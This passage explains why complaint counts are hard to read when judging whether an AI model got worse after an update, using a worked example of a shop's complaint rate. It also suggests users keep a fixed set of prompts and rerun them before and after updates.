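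The number of complaints is also hard to interpret. If 1% of the shop's 50,000 monthly conversations lead to a complaint, it receives 500 a month. If business grows by a fifth, it will receive 600 even though quality hasn't changed, and news of an update may prompt more people to look for faults. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Users can make their reports more informative by saving a set of prompts and running each one several times before and after an update. They have to start before anything seems wrong, because the company may not let them go back to the old version.
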